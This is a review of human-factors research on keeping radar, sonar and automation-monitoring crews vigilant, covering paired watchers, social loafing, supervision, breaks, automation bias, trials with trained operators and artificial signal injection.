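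Economists would expect some slackening even among people who care about the result. In the model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, each member of a team weighs the effort of being careful against the harm done if everyone fails. One person's care matters only when all the others have failed. That becomes less likely as the team grows, so each member chooses to be less reliable. The effect on the whole team depends on how much effort care takes. If halving the chance of a miss always takes the same extra effort, the model implies that the team's chance of failure stays the same however many people join. But a sailor watching for a submarine also has a personal stake in finding it and a superior to answer to.

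One published objection to Sagan applies less to watchers than to guards. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports that George Apostolakis doubted whether an additional guard counts as a backup, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job. An operator who sees a periscope can report it without help, so a second watcher does count as a backup. Bunn's concern about staffing applies directly to ships. He pointed out that a site can put more guards on duty by making the existing ones work longer hours, which leaves them overtired. A crew that doubles its watch without adding people also works longer hours, and the lost sleep may cancel the benefit of the second watcher.

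### Pairs in the booth at Fort Bliss

Bergum and Lehr tested pairs with the ring of lamps they used to study breaks. In their Experiment I, 42 trainees watched for 90 minutes without rest, with 24 signals an hour. Some sat alone. Others sat in pairs, could talk about anything except the signals, and were scored separately. The remaining trainees sat in pairs, could talk about the signals as well, and received one combined score.

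Pairs whose reports were pooled kept detection high for the whole 90 minutes. People working alone detected significantly fewer signals after the first half-hour and did not recover. Partners who sat side by side but were scored separately also declined, and their results did not differ reliably from those of people working alone.

The side-by-side result does not rule out a benefit. Bergum and Lehr showed detection rates only in graphs, but their statistical tables imply the average differences. In each half-hour, pooled pairs detected about 2.5 more of the 12 signals than people working alone, a difference of 21 percentage points. Side-by-side partners detected about 1.4 more, a difference of 12 points. With 14 people in each group, the 12-point difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm.

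The pooled result has two weaknesses. The pooled group had 14 people in seven pairs, but the statistical analysis uses 14 scores for it. If each pair's score was entered twice, the evidence is weaker than the published significance level (*p* < .01) suggests. The pooled pairs were also the only ones who could discuss the signals, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of counting a signal as detected when either person reported it from the effect of discussion. Bergum and Lehr could have separated the two effects by also pooling the records of the side-by-side partners, but they published no such comparison.

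A pair can perform steadily even when both partners have become less alert. If each person's detection rate fell from 80 to 60 percent, and they missed signals independently, the chance that at least one of them detects a signal would fall only from 96 to 84 percent. Pairing therefore masks part of each person's decline, which helps the crew as long as the partners do not get much worse or begin to miss the same signals.

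Two further experiments each compared 20 people who watched alone with 20 who sat in pairs but were scored separately. In Experiment II, with 24 signals an hour, the paired trainees generally did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Experiment III, with six signals an hour, neither group had any marked advantage. Detection declined in all four groups. Targets at sea are rarer still, so Experiment III gives little reason to expect that company alone will keep a sonar operator alert.

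### What the partners' scores had in common

Bergum and Lehr found that partners tended to perform alike, with a correlation between their scores of .709 in Experiment II and .773 in Experiment III. These correlations measure how similar partners' scores were, not how often both missed the same signal, so they can't be used in the formula for coinciding misses.

The correlations compare people's total scores across ten pairs. They show that people with high scores usually sat beside others with high scores. The *r* in the formula measures whether one person is more likely to miss an individual signal when the other misses it too. If two partners each detect 18 of the 36 signals in a session, their total scores match, but the pair could detect only 18 signals if both miss the same ones, or all 36 if each detects what the other misses.

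Whether paired operators have similar totals still matters for pooling, though less directly. Suppose half of all operators detect 90 percent of signals, the other half detect 50 percent, and the members of each pair miss signals independently. Pairs of similar operators would detect 87 percent on average, random pairs 91 percent, and pairs of one strong and one weak operator 95 percent. A watch officer who knows the operators' abilities could therefore improve detection somewhat by pairing strong operators with weak ones.

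That advice assumes that a person's ability doesn't depend on their partner. But the trainees were assigned to their groups at random, so similar scores suggest that the partners influenced each other. Bergum and Lehr ruled out secret exchanges of information, because they had listened in at random and the pattern of responses did not fit. They suggested that the partners competed or were stimulated by conversation. If partners do influence each other, a weak one might lower a strong one's score, and mixing abilities could do harm. Each experiment had only ten pairs, so the strength of the correlation is quite uncertain.

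### Supervision, breaks and pairs together

In Experiment VI, Bergum and Lehr tested whether trainees detected more signals with a partner, with breaks, or with both. Twenty trainees watched in pairs without breaks, twenty watched alone with breaks, and twenty watched in pairs with breaks. The pairs with breaks detected the most signals and the pairs without breaks the fewest, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a partner to regular breaks, which need fewer people.

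Visits from a superior improved detection much more than a partner of equal rank did. In Experiment XIII, trainees watched for 135 minutes with 12 signals an hour. A lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each supervised trainee about four times and pointed out any missed signals. The supervised group did better throughout, and by the last part of the session the difference had reached 46 percentage points. Results did not differ significantly between the colonel's visits and the sergeant's. Comparing experiments, Bergum and Lehr calculated that supervised trainees made 36 percent as many errors as unsupervised ones, while paired trainees made 69 percent as many as those working alone.

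The visits may have helped in several ways. They interrupted a dull task, gave the trainees feedback and meant that an officer might catch them not paying attention. Trainees may also have taken a visit as a cue that a signal was coming, because the visitors entered between signals and stayed until at least one had appeared. That could have helped with only a few of the 27 signals, so it cannot explain most of the difference. The unsupervised trainees were also told they could do anything that did not interfere with watching, which may have made them unusually relaxed. The statistical table covers 30 people while the text describes 40, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

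A naval watch supervisor who walks between consoles is closer to this arrangement than to a permanent second watcher. One supervisor can visit many operators, so the method needs few extra people. But the colonel knew when the signals were due and could point out every miss. At sea nobody knows when signals are due, so a supervisor can correct only the misses he or she happens to see.

Bergum and Lehr combined supervision, breaks and a partner in their final study, Experiment XIV, which lasted 150 minutes. Three groups each had a different two of these, and a fourth had all three. They pooled the partners' reports. Supervised pairs without breaks scored highest, ahead of the group with all three, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Detection declined slightly in all four groups. Bergum and Lehr concluded that breaks added little to a supervised pair.

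The break schedule weakens that conclusion. Each partner had four ten-minute breaks, taken at different times so that someone was always watching. Bergum and Lehr estimated that one person was watching alone for 40 percent of the session, but two people with 40 minutes of rest each would leave a single watcher for 80 of the 150 minutes, or 53 percent. The groups with breaks had two people watching for only about half the session, yet they did about as well as a pair that never rested. No one in the study watched alone throughout without any help, so we cannot tell from it how much any of the combinations improved on an ordinary watch.

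### Larger teams and longer sessions

A team that must decide together may lose the protection of pooling. In *Team performance on monitoring tasks*, Ilgen, Hollenbeck and colleagues (1995) had 20 teams of four work through two three-hour sessions of a simulated naval command task. The vigilance decrement reduced the quality of the teams' decisions much as it does for individuals. Performance also fell after a critical signal, which the researchers called a postcritical signal decrement.

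This is consistent with the steady performance of the pooled pairs at Fort Bliss, because the tasks were very different. A pooled pair succeeds if either person presses a button, but a command team has to combine information and agree on what it means, so one alert member may not be enough. The drop after a critical signal would be dangerous for pooled watchers too if it affected both of them. Both may turn their attention to a new contact, and they could then miss a second one as easily as one person would.

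### Pairs watching simulated drones

Later experiments used the surveillance tasks of drone crews and measured how a partner affected the operator's effort and stress. *Team Vigilance* (Garcia, Baldwin and colleagues, 2011) found, as earlier studies had, that teams monitoring simulated uncrewed aircraft detected more targets than single operators. Team members had a higher workload than people who watched alone but reported less distress. In *The Independence and Interdependence of Coacting Observers*, people watched a video display for aircraft on collision courses. Pairs whose members worked independently again detected more than single observers and felt less distress afterwards, but their workload did not differ.

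Neither result suggests that people slacken when they have a partner. The concern before the collision experiment was the opposite, that observers afraid of looking less competent than their partners would find the task more stressful. *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload* similarly predicted that a partner would improve accuracy on false alarms but increase workload and stress. As its title indicates, workload may instead fall.

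Loafing may have failed to appear because the partners responded independently, which left a separate record of each one's performance. A crew could keep separate records by giving each watcher a button and logging both, even though either report is enough to raise the alarm. The crew could also use the log to count how often both watchers missed the same known targets, such as test signals inserted by the ship, and so judge how much protection the second watcher provides.

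Reported effort is only indirect evidence about loafing, however. A tired person may find a task demanding while paying less attention to it, and lower distress may mean only that the session was more pleasant. The finding that groups detect more than individuals does not rule out loafing either, because pooling can produce that advantage even when both partners have become somewhat less attentive.

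In all of these pairs, both people could watch everything a single operator would have. A crew under pressure may instead split the display, or give the second person the radio and the paperwork. Each person would then have less to do, but neither would be watching for what the other missed.

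## Experiments on two people checking an automated system

Many consoles show a computer's conclusion about a contact as well as the raw echo. If the computer labels a contact as an airliner, the operator can accept the label or cross-check it against the contact's height, speed and course. Unlike noticing a blip, which may appear at any moment, cross-checking is a deliberate act, and the operator decides each time whether it is worth the effort.

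### A machine that is nearly always right

Checking a reliable machine is unrewarding because almost every check only confirms what the operator has already read. As Cymek and colleagues explain, people who work with such a machine can learn to check it less, which psychologists call learned carelessness. This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without verifying it or despite evidence against it.

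In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students in a simulated cockpit. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. For half of the students, a computer announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with this aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although both groups had the same map and gauges. The computer also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the computer was not.

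Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. The question for a crew is whether a second person can catch the aid's few errors without losing that advantage.

Failures that raise no alarm are harder to catch, because nothing prompts the operator to look. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each monitored several automated displays alone. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when their workload was high.

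### Crews in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second crew member would reduce these errors. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 48 of the 144 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

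The students had six opportunities for each kind of error. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and pairs did not differ reliably from individuals on either.

With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very likely have detected a benefit as large as the pooling formula predicts. If partners had noticed problems independently, as the formula assumes, an overall average of 1.85 omissions would imply about 2.6 for people working alone and 1.1 for pairs.

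The reason for the failure is less clear, because the experimenters did not record who had looked at what. The co-pilots may have made less effort, or the arithmetic may have kept them busy. Some may have noticed a problem but told the pilot too late, since a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

Training reduced commission errors more than a partner did. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. None of these measures reduced omissions. Even a well-trained person gets no cue to check a gauge when the instruction is missing, whereas a wrong instruction at least draws attention to the gauge.

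Pilots made the same kinds of error in a parallel NASA simulation. But the simulation used only two-person crews, so it cannot show how much the second pilot contributed.

### The simulated chemical plant

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin measured effort directly by recording every check. In their 2007 and 2013 studies, which Cymek and colleagues summarize, people who believed a crewmate shared the monitoring checked the automation less than people working alone. But those working alone checked nearly everything, so a pair had little room to do better.

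The 2016 experiment was designed to make that comparison. Its 36 participants, all but one of them students, did three tasks on one screen. They calculated orders for chemicals, worked valves to change coolant, and monitored an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber the system displayed a diagnosis, such as a high temperature, and the action it was about to take. To do a full check, a participant had to click to open two readings. If a participant did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared.

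One group did everything alone. The experimenters told the other group that the person at the next workstation shared the monitoring, that a check by either would count for both, and that only the team's result mattered. Partners sat behind partitions and could not talk. The experiment had 144 trials over about 48 minutes. The automation never failed, although participants believed it might.

| | Trials fully checked (of 144) | Percentage |
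|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| Each person sharing the task | 84.56 | 59% |
| Two sharers combined | 125.00 | 87% |
| Calculated: two independent people at the solo rate | 137 | 95% |
| Calculated: two independent people at the sharers' rate | 119 | 83% |

Each person sharing the task made a quarter fewer checks than a person working alone, a statistically significant difference. Together, two partners covered 12 fewer trials than two people working independently at the solo rate would have. The shortfall arose because each partner checked less, not because they duplicated each other's checks, since they covered slightly more trials than chance would predict from their reduced rates.

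Cymek and colleagues concluded that social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, because the pair's 125 checks were not significantly more than one person's 112. The experiment was too small to establish this. Its published test statistic is compatible with a range from about 6 fewer checks to about 31 more, which includes the 25 extra checks expected from two people working independently. The test also appears to count each pair's score twice, which would make the true range wider. The evidence that individuals reduced their effort is much stronger than the evidence that the second person added nothing.

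People who shared the task checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more, perhaps because practice made them faster. The pairs' advantage almost disappeared after about the first eight minutes. If the trend continued, it would be a serious problem on a watch of several hours, but 48 minutes is too short to show whether it would.

People who shared the task reported feeling as motivated and as accountable for the result as people who worked alone. A watch officer might therefore learn very little by asking a crew whether they were still checking carefully.

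### Individual feedback as a remedy

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) then tested whether people would keep checking if they expected someone to look at their individual results. In two experiments, participants again cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, but this time the system sometimes failed. Some worked alone, some worked with a partner and believed that only the team's performance would count, and some worked with a partner but expected individual feedback after the experiment.

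People who shared the task without expecting feedback made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined results of each pair were no better than one person's. Those who shared the task and expected feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so their pairs outperformed individuals.

A 25 percent drop in each person's detection rate can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second person. If one person finds 80 percent of failures alone, each of two people sharing the task would find 60 percent. Working independently, the two would find 84 percent between them, four percentage points more than one person alone.

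The remedy took comparatively little effort, since expecting feedback was enough. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, similarly found that people who felt accountable in a routine error-checking task could work more accurately and for longer. They also found that a backup could strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on its status.

Professionals may respond less readily to accountability. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits in flight scenarios where they could make omission and commission errors. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

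### Checking one after the other

Two people can also check in sequence, with or without the second seeing the first one's verdict. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes experiments from 2022 in which Cymek and Manzey tested both arrangements in the simulated chemical plant. Neither person reduced their effort when the verdict was hidden, but the second checker made far fewer checks when it was visible and the first checker was nearly always right.

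The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into their other task. This counts against the explanation of the 2016 result that people who shared the checking had sensibly moved their effort to the arithmetic and valve tasks. In both later experiments, however, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

Cymek then removed the other tasks. Sixty people searched 320 images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a letter E hidden in visual noise, while ignoring similar-looking Fs. There were only 36 Es. People working alone found 40 percent of them. Pairs whose members could not see each other's marks found 71 percent, somewhat more than the 64 percent expected from two people working independently. False alarms were rare, averaging 3 per session for pairs and 1.6 for people working alone.

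In a second experiment with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The experimenters had scripted the marks to be correct for three-quarters of the session and then to stop, which left nine targets unmarked. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. But they found 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets on average, almost as many as the 3.21 found by people working alone, while pairs found 6.06.

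Pairs probably did so much better here because a person working alone missed most of the targets, which left many for a second person to find. In the chemical plant, one diligent person could have checked nearly everything. The participants searching images also had no other work to neglect, and the experiments cannot show which difference mattered more. Still, the results support having a second operator examine a faint sonar trace more strongly than they support having two people confirm a computer's routine labels. They also suggest that the second operator should decide before seeing the first one's judgement.

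### A machine as the other checker

If a machine does one of the two checks, the second check needs no extra person. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (*Lean back or lean in?*, 2023) tested whether people put in less effort with a robot partner, as they do with a human one. They analysed the results of 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved, so the computer could record where each student looked and for how long.

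About half the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The experimenters had scripted the marks, which were all correct for the first three-quarters of the session but omitted five defects in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, while those working with the robot found 3.3.

The two groups did not differ reliably in how much of each board they uncovered or how long they searched. Cymek and colleagues suggested that participants paired with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. The statistical support for the difference in detection is modest. The published *p*-value (.029) is close to what a one-tailed test would give, and the more usual two-tailed test would give about .07.

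It is also uncertain whether this was social loafing. The robot's partners had seen correct marks on 72 defects in a row, while the people working alone had seen no marks. Anyone might come to trust such marks, whether a teammate or software made them. The cause matters for a crew because feedback on individual performance addresses loafing, while misplaced trust may need training or practice with a machine that sometimes fails.

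Even with a less attentive partner, the robot and the person together caught more defects than a person working alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If its partners left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, together they caught about 94, compared with about 77 for people working alone. A poor human check of a good machine's work can therefore catch more than a careful human search without the machine. However, the machine may miss the targets that matter most, such as an aircraft that an enemy has disguised.

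Research on AI partners from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites earlier findings that people make less effort when an AI's predictions are confident. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a result that may seem to conflict with this. In a study of 302 people, set in a bank where loan processing had led to discrimination, participants took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was human (47.81 against 40.81 on a 100-point scale). But people who feel responsible do not necessarily check, and the students who worked with the robot also said they felt responsible for the task.

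People can also do too much. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), participants used their controls more often with an AI teammate than with human ones, and those teams performed worse. The researchers thought participants were trying to make up for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings. None of these three works measured how often people verify an AI checker's conclusions, and I found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that did.

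In the robot experiment, the machine always went first. A machine could instead inspect the picture separately and reveal its answer only after the operator had decided. People did not slack off when they worked this way with a human partner whose answer they could not see, but they might with a machine. The operator would also lose the time saved by having the machine go first.

### Which crews can tell who checked

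The Berlin results suggest that a crew should know what each of its members has contributed. This is easy when two radar operators take turns at one set, as in the U.S. Navy's half-hour rotation of 1945, because only one of them is responsible at any moment. A sonar supervisor standing behind the operators can also see what each one reports, but anything the supervisor overlooks may go unnoticed.

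Pairs who share a display and make a single report, and crews that decide jointly, are much more like the pairs in the chemical plant. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, suggests that the two pilots of an Apache attack helicopter can benefit from "social redundancy" on battlefields where enemy troops are hard to recognize. But the pilots' agreement that a target is hostile does not show whether either of them verified it.

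A practical advantage of cross-checking over watching for blips is that it can leave a record. A console could log which operator opened the data behind each label, and a supervisor could review the log with each operator after the watch. I found no public account of an armed force doing this. A log would not be enough on its own, since people working with the robot uncovered the boards as thoroughly as anyone and still found fewer defects. A method from airport security could also test attention. Cymek notes that checkpoint X-ray machines insert images of fake threats into the pictures screeners see. A ship could similarly insert a few wrong labels during training or a quiet watch, provided that nobody could act on them as real.

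It is unclear how far these results apply to trained crews. The experiments show that just believing they have a partner can make people check less, and that expecting individual feedback can prevent this, but they can't show how large either effect would be at sea. The students were mostly strangers who could not talk to each other, they had no superior to answer to, and nobody would die if they missed a failure. A trained crew can question a doubtful label together, although accident investigators have described watch teams whose members failed to correct one another.

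Laboratory experiments could just as easily understate the problem. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the robot experiment's researchers point out that participants know they are being watched. Onnasch, the senior author, expects motivation to drop more in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Many military watches fit that description, but they also have supervisors and much higher stakes. Cymek proposes testing skilled workers in their real workplaces.

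## Trials with trained radar and sonar operators

Experimenters have seldom tested serving operators at the consoles they use on duty. The best-known exception took place at North Bay, Ontario, where Canadian crews working for the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) identify all aircraft entering Canadian airspace. Most other trials used simulators, and their results range from a decline in performance within the first two hours to no measurable change.

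### Air defence operators at North Bay

In *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, Pigeau and colleagues (1995) measured how long operators at North Bay took to notice aircraft on their displays. The National Research Council's study of air traffic control, *Flight to the Future* (1997), describes the method. Sixteen experienced operators followed their normal procedures at real consoles, which combined data from several radar sites. The researchers mixed simulated aircraft with the live traffic and scored only the simulated ones, which they said looked exactly like the rest. They also varied sector size, watch length and shift.

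The display showed aircraft as beacon tracks or search tracks. A beacon track came from an aircraft's transponder, a device that replies to radar signals. A search track came from the radar echo alone, usually because the aircraft was light and had no transponder. Over time, operators became slower to notice search tracks but not beacon tracks. The National Research Council attributes the difference to memory, since operators had to compare a search track with a remembered standard, as in the tasks where Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity.

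Even for search tracks, the slowing appeared with only one sector size and only at night. Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, reports that time on task had no overall effect and that the decline occurred on the midnight-to-07:00 shift. Pigeau and colleagues concluded that a vigilance decrement can occur in real surveillance work but is weaker than in the laboratory.

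With only 16 operators and many combinations of track, sector and shift, a slowdown in one combination could be partly due to chance. But it appeared where one would expect it, with the harder signals and at the hour when people are sleepiest. The published summaries do not give detection times for each shift, so we cannot tell how much slower operators were on the midnight shift.

The experiment may also have made the operators look more alert than they usually are, because the simulated aircraft gave them more to notice. North Bay is busy even without them. *Waking up with a fresh perspective* (Riendeau, 2019) reports that its crews track more than 200,000 flights a year, an average of about 23 an hour for the whole centre. Sonar operators may wait days for a single target, so a weak decrement at North Bay does not show that theirs would also be weak.

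The results give little reason to shorten spells during the day, but some reason to shorten them at night. Night shifts may also have become longer since the experiment. Riendeau describes crews who worked two 12-hour days followed by two 12-hour nights, and nobody has published a similar trial of the last five hours of a 12-hour night shift.

### Twenty minutes or an hour

SKYbrary's aviation safety note *Attention and Vigilance (OGHFA BN)* states that 20 minutes of activity followed by 20 minutes of rest is better than 60 minutes of each, especially at night. It illustrates the claim with a graph of how quickly air traffic controllers detected aircraft, but cites no source.

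The graph may come from the North Bay experiment, in which Pigeau and colleagues also timed the detection of aircraft and varied both watch length and shift. However, their subjects were surveillance operators rather than air traffic controllers, and they do not mention rest schedules in their abstract. The connection is plausible, but the comparison should not be cited as a NORAD finding until someone matches the graph to the paper.

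If the comparison is sound, it matters because the two schedules need the same number of people, and the shorter spells require only more handovers. During a seven-hour night, operators would hand over the display 20 times if they changed every 20 minutes and six times if they changed every hour.

Canadian air traffic control records suggest that those extra handovers could lead to more mistakes. The National Research Council cites Stager and Hameluck's analysis of 265 operating irregularities. About 40 percent happened within 30 minutes of the controller taking over the position, 70 percent within an hour and 85 percent within 90 minutes. If every controller had stayed for two hours and the risk had been constant, the figures would have been 25, 50 and 75 percent.

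Many controllers probably left before two hours were up, so more incidents would fall early in the spell even if the risk never changed. Traffic also varied during the shift. Stager and Hameluck considered whether new arrivals made mistakes because they were still forming a picture of the traffic, but found no direct support. The records therefore do not prove that handovers cause errors, but errors were not concentrated at the end of long spells, as they would be if fatigue at the console were the main problem.

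Controllers also have more to keep them alert than a surveillance operator who only watches, since they talk to pilots and direct aircraft. At the time of the National Research Council's study, US rules let controllers stay at a position for up to two hours. The study found no evidence of a significant loss of vigilance within that limit.

### When controllers only watch

In a US Federal Aviation Administration study, *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1982) tested 16 air traffic control instructors from the agency's academy, who averaged more than ten years' experience in the field. Each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours and had no other task. The screen always showed 16 aircraft, each labelled with its identity, altitude and speed. Ten times in each half-hour, one aircraft's altitude changed to a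 value outside the permitted range, and the controller had to press a button.

Thackray and Touchstone compared the controllers with 16 college students who had done the same task in an earlier study. The controllers were faster throughout and missed only two of 640 signals between them. Half of the students missed at least one signal, and five missed between two and four. Experience had made the controllers better at the task, but they slowed down in the last half-hour about as much as the students did.

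From this, Thackray and Touchstone suggested that 90 minutes may be the longest that people can sustain steady attention on such a task. The figure is approximate, because they averaged detection times over half-hours and tested only one session length. They acknowledged that the slowing was small in absolute terms, but worried that it reflected lapses of attention, which had caused the slowing in their earlier studies and might leave a controller unready for an emergency.

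An abnormal altitude stayed on the screen for up to a minute, so a controller whose attention lapsed for ten seconds could still catch it. Like Adams's results, the 90-minute figure therefore applies only to displays on which the signal stays visible long enough to be noticed after a brief lapse.

Even on a display of this kind, how long an operator can safely watch depends on what they have to notice. The National Research Council describes a later experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, in which students watched 16 aircraft on two flight paths for two hours. Some signals were obvious, with "XXX" replacing the altitude. For others, students had to notice that two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude.

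| | Obvious label change | Two aircraft at the same altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the first hour | none | about 4% |
| Missed in the second hour | none | 13% |
| Time to detect | about 9 seconds, with little change | from about 19 to about 28 seconds |

An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 1.2 nautical miles in the nine seconds that students lost. Two hours was too long for comparing altitudes but acceptable for noticing the label change, although the same people watched for both on the same screen. A single time limit for radar work would be too strict for one task or too loose for the other.

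Tired controllers may work more slowly to stay accurate. *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, a recent study of controllers on shift work, found this trade-off. It also found that sleepiness rose during shifts and was higher at night, and that some impairments were present before the shift began. Supervisors who count only missed aircraft could therefore overlook a decline in performance, and shorter spells at the screen can't fix impairments that operators already have when they arrive.

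### Two hours of simulated sonar

A U.S. Navy laboratory obtained the most favourable result for long spells on watch. Russotti and Greeb (1973), in *Aural Detection Performance Over a 129 Minute Simulated Sonar Watch*, tested 18 experienced submarine sonar operators from operational boats. Each operator listened to ship noise and turned a handwheel to search different bearings, as on a real passive sonar. A target grew louder as the wheel approached its bearing and faded as it moved past.

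The session consisted of three 43-minute periods, each with six contacts. The first five contacts came from a recording of about 25 minutes. For the remaining 18 minutes, the experimenters used the sixth contact to measure how faint a target the operator could detect. They began with the target too quiet to hear and raised it by two decibels whenever the operator had swept past it three times without reporting it. After an accurate report, they moved the target to a new bearing and made it two decibels quieter. By repeating this, they found the level at which the operator detected the target half the time.

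That level did not change significantly between the measurements that ended at 43, 86 and 129 minutes. It also did not differ significantly from the level in a test the day before. The operators had from one to 11.5 years of experience, which had no clear relation to their performance.

Russotti and Greeb attributed the steady performance to the moderate rate of contacts, which they described as "not-unusual". Their schedule had six recorded contacts in 43 minutes, each lasting from three to seven minutes, with pauses of no more than 80 seconds between them. A target was therefore present for roughly nine-tenths of the recorded time, which made the task very different from listening to an empty sea.

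The experimenters also told operators whether each contact they reported was real. Such feedback improves performance on watch, but a submarine crew can rarely provide it immediately. The operators had no watches and did not know how much time had passed. Russotti and Greeb thought performance might have declined if the operators had known. Bergum and Lehr's trainees who could follow the time did fall behind in the middle of the session.

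Russotti and Greeb found no significant change among 18 people, but this does not rule out a small one, especially as they published no average levels in decibels. Their result is still useful evidence that two hours of listening does not by itself impair a trained operator's hearing or ability to search. If sonar operators miss targets after half an hour on a quiet night, it is more likely because they have stopped expecting any or their attention has wandered.

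Arrabito and colleagues also cite three sonar studies by the psychologist W. P. Colquhoun, from 1967 to 1977, as evidence that performance declines in sonar monitoring. In the 1967 study, people took part in eight sessions of a simulated listening task. They were told to report a target only when they were certain of it in four sessions, and to report anything that resembled one in the other four. They detected a substantially higher percentage of targets under the second instruction.

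The signals and the listeners were the same in both conditions, so the listeners must have been able to hear many of the targets they missed when they were being cautious. A sonar supervisor who asked operators to report doubtful contacts, and accepted more false alarms, could recover some of those targets without changing the length of the watch.

Colquhoun also contributed to a 1976 experiment that compared sound, visual and combined signals. See reports that people detected 53.4 percent of signals by ear, 40.5 percent by eye and 60 percent with both. False alarms stayed between 4.5 and 5.2 percent, so the gain did not come from people being more willing to report signals. Giving sonar operators both sound and a picture may therefore be a better first step than shortening their spells, although these overall averages do not show whether doing so slows the decline in detection over time.

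### Four hours on a ship's bridge

Officers on a ship's bridge stand four-hour watches, far longer than any of the simulated radar or sonar sessions. In *A Simulation Study of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation*, D'Amico, Kaufman and Saxe (1986) tested 25 experienced second mates from the merchant fleet on such a watch in a full-scale bridge simulator. About half had slept for seven and a half hours, and the others had not slept at all. Some stood watch from 08:00 to noon, and the rest from noon to 16:00. During each watch, three ships appeared on the horizon and one instrument failed.

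Officers who had slept detected the ships significantly faster overall than those who had not. The effect of hours on watch was much less clear. The officers felt that their performance deteriorated, and many daydreamed to relieve the boredom. Yet they generally used the radar more as the watch went on, except for the sleepless afternoon group, who consulted it less often while detecting ships late in the watch. The experimenters could measure radar use precisely because officers had to hold down a button to see the picture.

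The officers may have used the radar more to make up for failing attention, or just because they had little else to do. With only four events in four hours, the experiment was unlikely to show how detection changed from hour to hour. D'Amico and colleagues admitted that even their conclusions about sleep rested on many weak indicators.

In a longer simulation described by See, Van Leeuwen and colleagues had 30 bridge officers stand watch four hours on and eight off for eight days, and gave them a vigilance test at the beginning and end of every watch. In all the watch periods, officers responded more slowly and had more lapses at the end than at the beginning. The test did not measure whether they noticed ships, but the results suggest that four hours is long enough to reduce alertness even when the work is varied.

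Neither simulation supports keeping an operator at a single console for four hours. Bridge officers look out of the windows, check instruments and consult the radar when they choose, so they switch tasks often during a watch. The closest equivalent in a combat information center would be a four-hour watch in which operators rotate between the radar, the plot and the telephones.

### Adding artificial targets

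A ship can also give operators more to find, without changing the length of their spell at the display, by using signal injection. A computer adds artificial targets that closely resemble real ones. Arrabito and colleagues report that Mackie, Wylie and Smith tested this in 1994 with people who watched a visual display for passive sonar targets. The participants detected more targets, and detected them sooner, with injection.

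Injecting artificial targets may work partly by making the task less dull, and partly by reversing the vicious circle of falling expectations. In another experiment, from 1961, Colquhoun found that people detected more when targets made up a larger share of all events, but not when targets merely became more frequent. This suggests that a ship should inject artificial targets without adding clutter, since adding both might gain nothing.

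The cost is that an operator who expects more targets will also mistake more harmless echoes for them. The signal detection formula for the best criterion gives an idea of the scale. Suppose an operator with a *d′* of 2.5 sees 20 real targets and 1,000 harmless echoes in half an hour, and the stakes are equal. The ship then adds 80 artificial targets, and the operator adjusts to the new mixture:

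| | Best β | Real targets reported (of 20) | Harmless echoes reported (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without injection | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| With 80 artificial targets | 10 | 13 | 15 |

The operator finds five more real targets but also reports 13 more false contacts. On a patrol where a real target appears once a week, false contacts would still come every half-hour, so there would be far more of them for each extra detection. A false contact does more harm if the submarine changes course or breaks its silence to investigate than if it only logs the contact.

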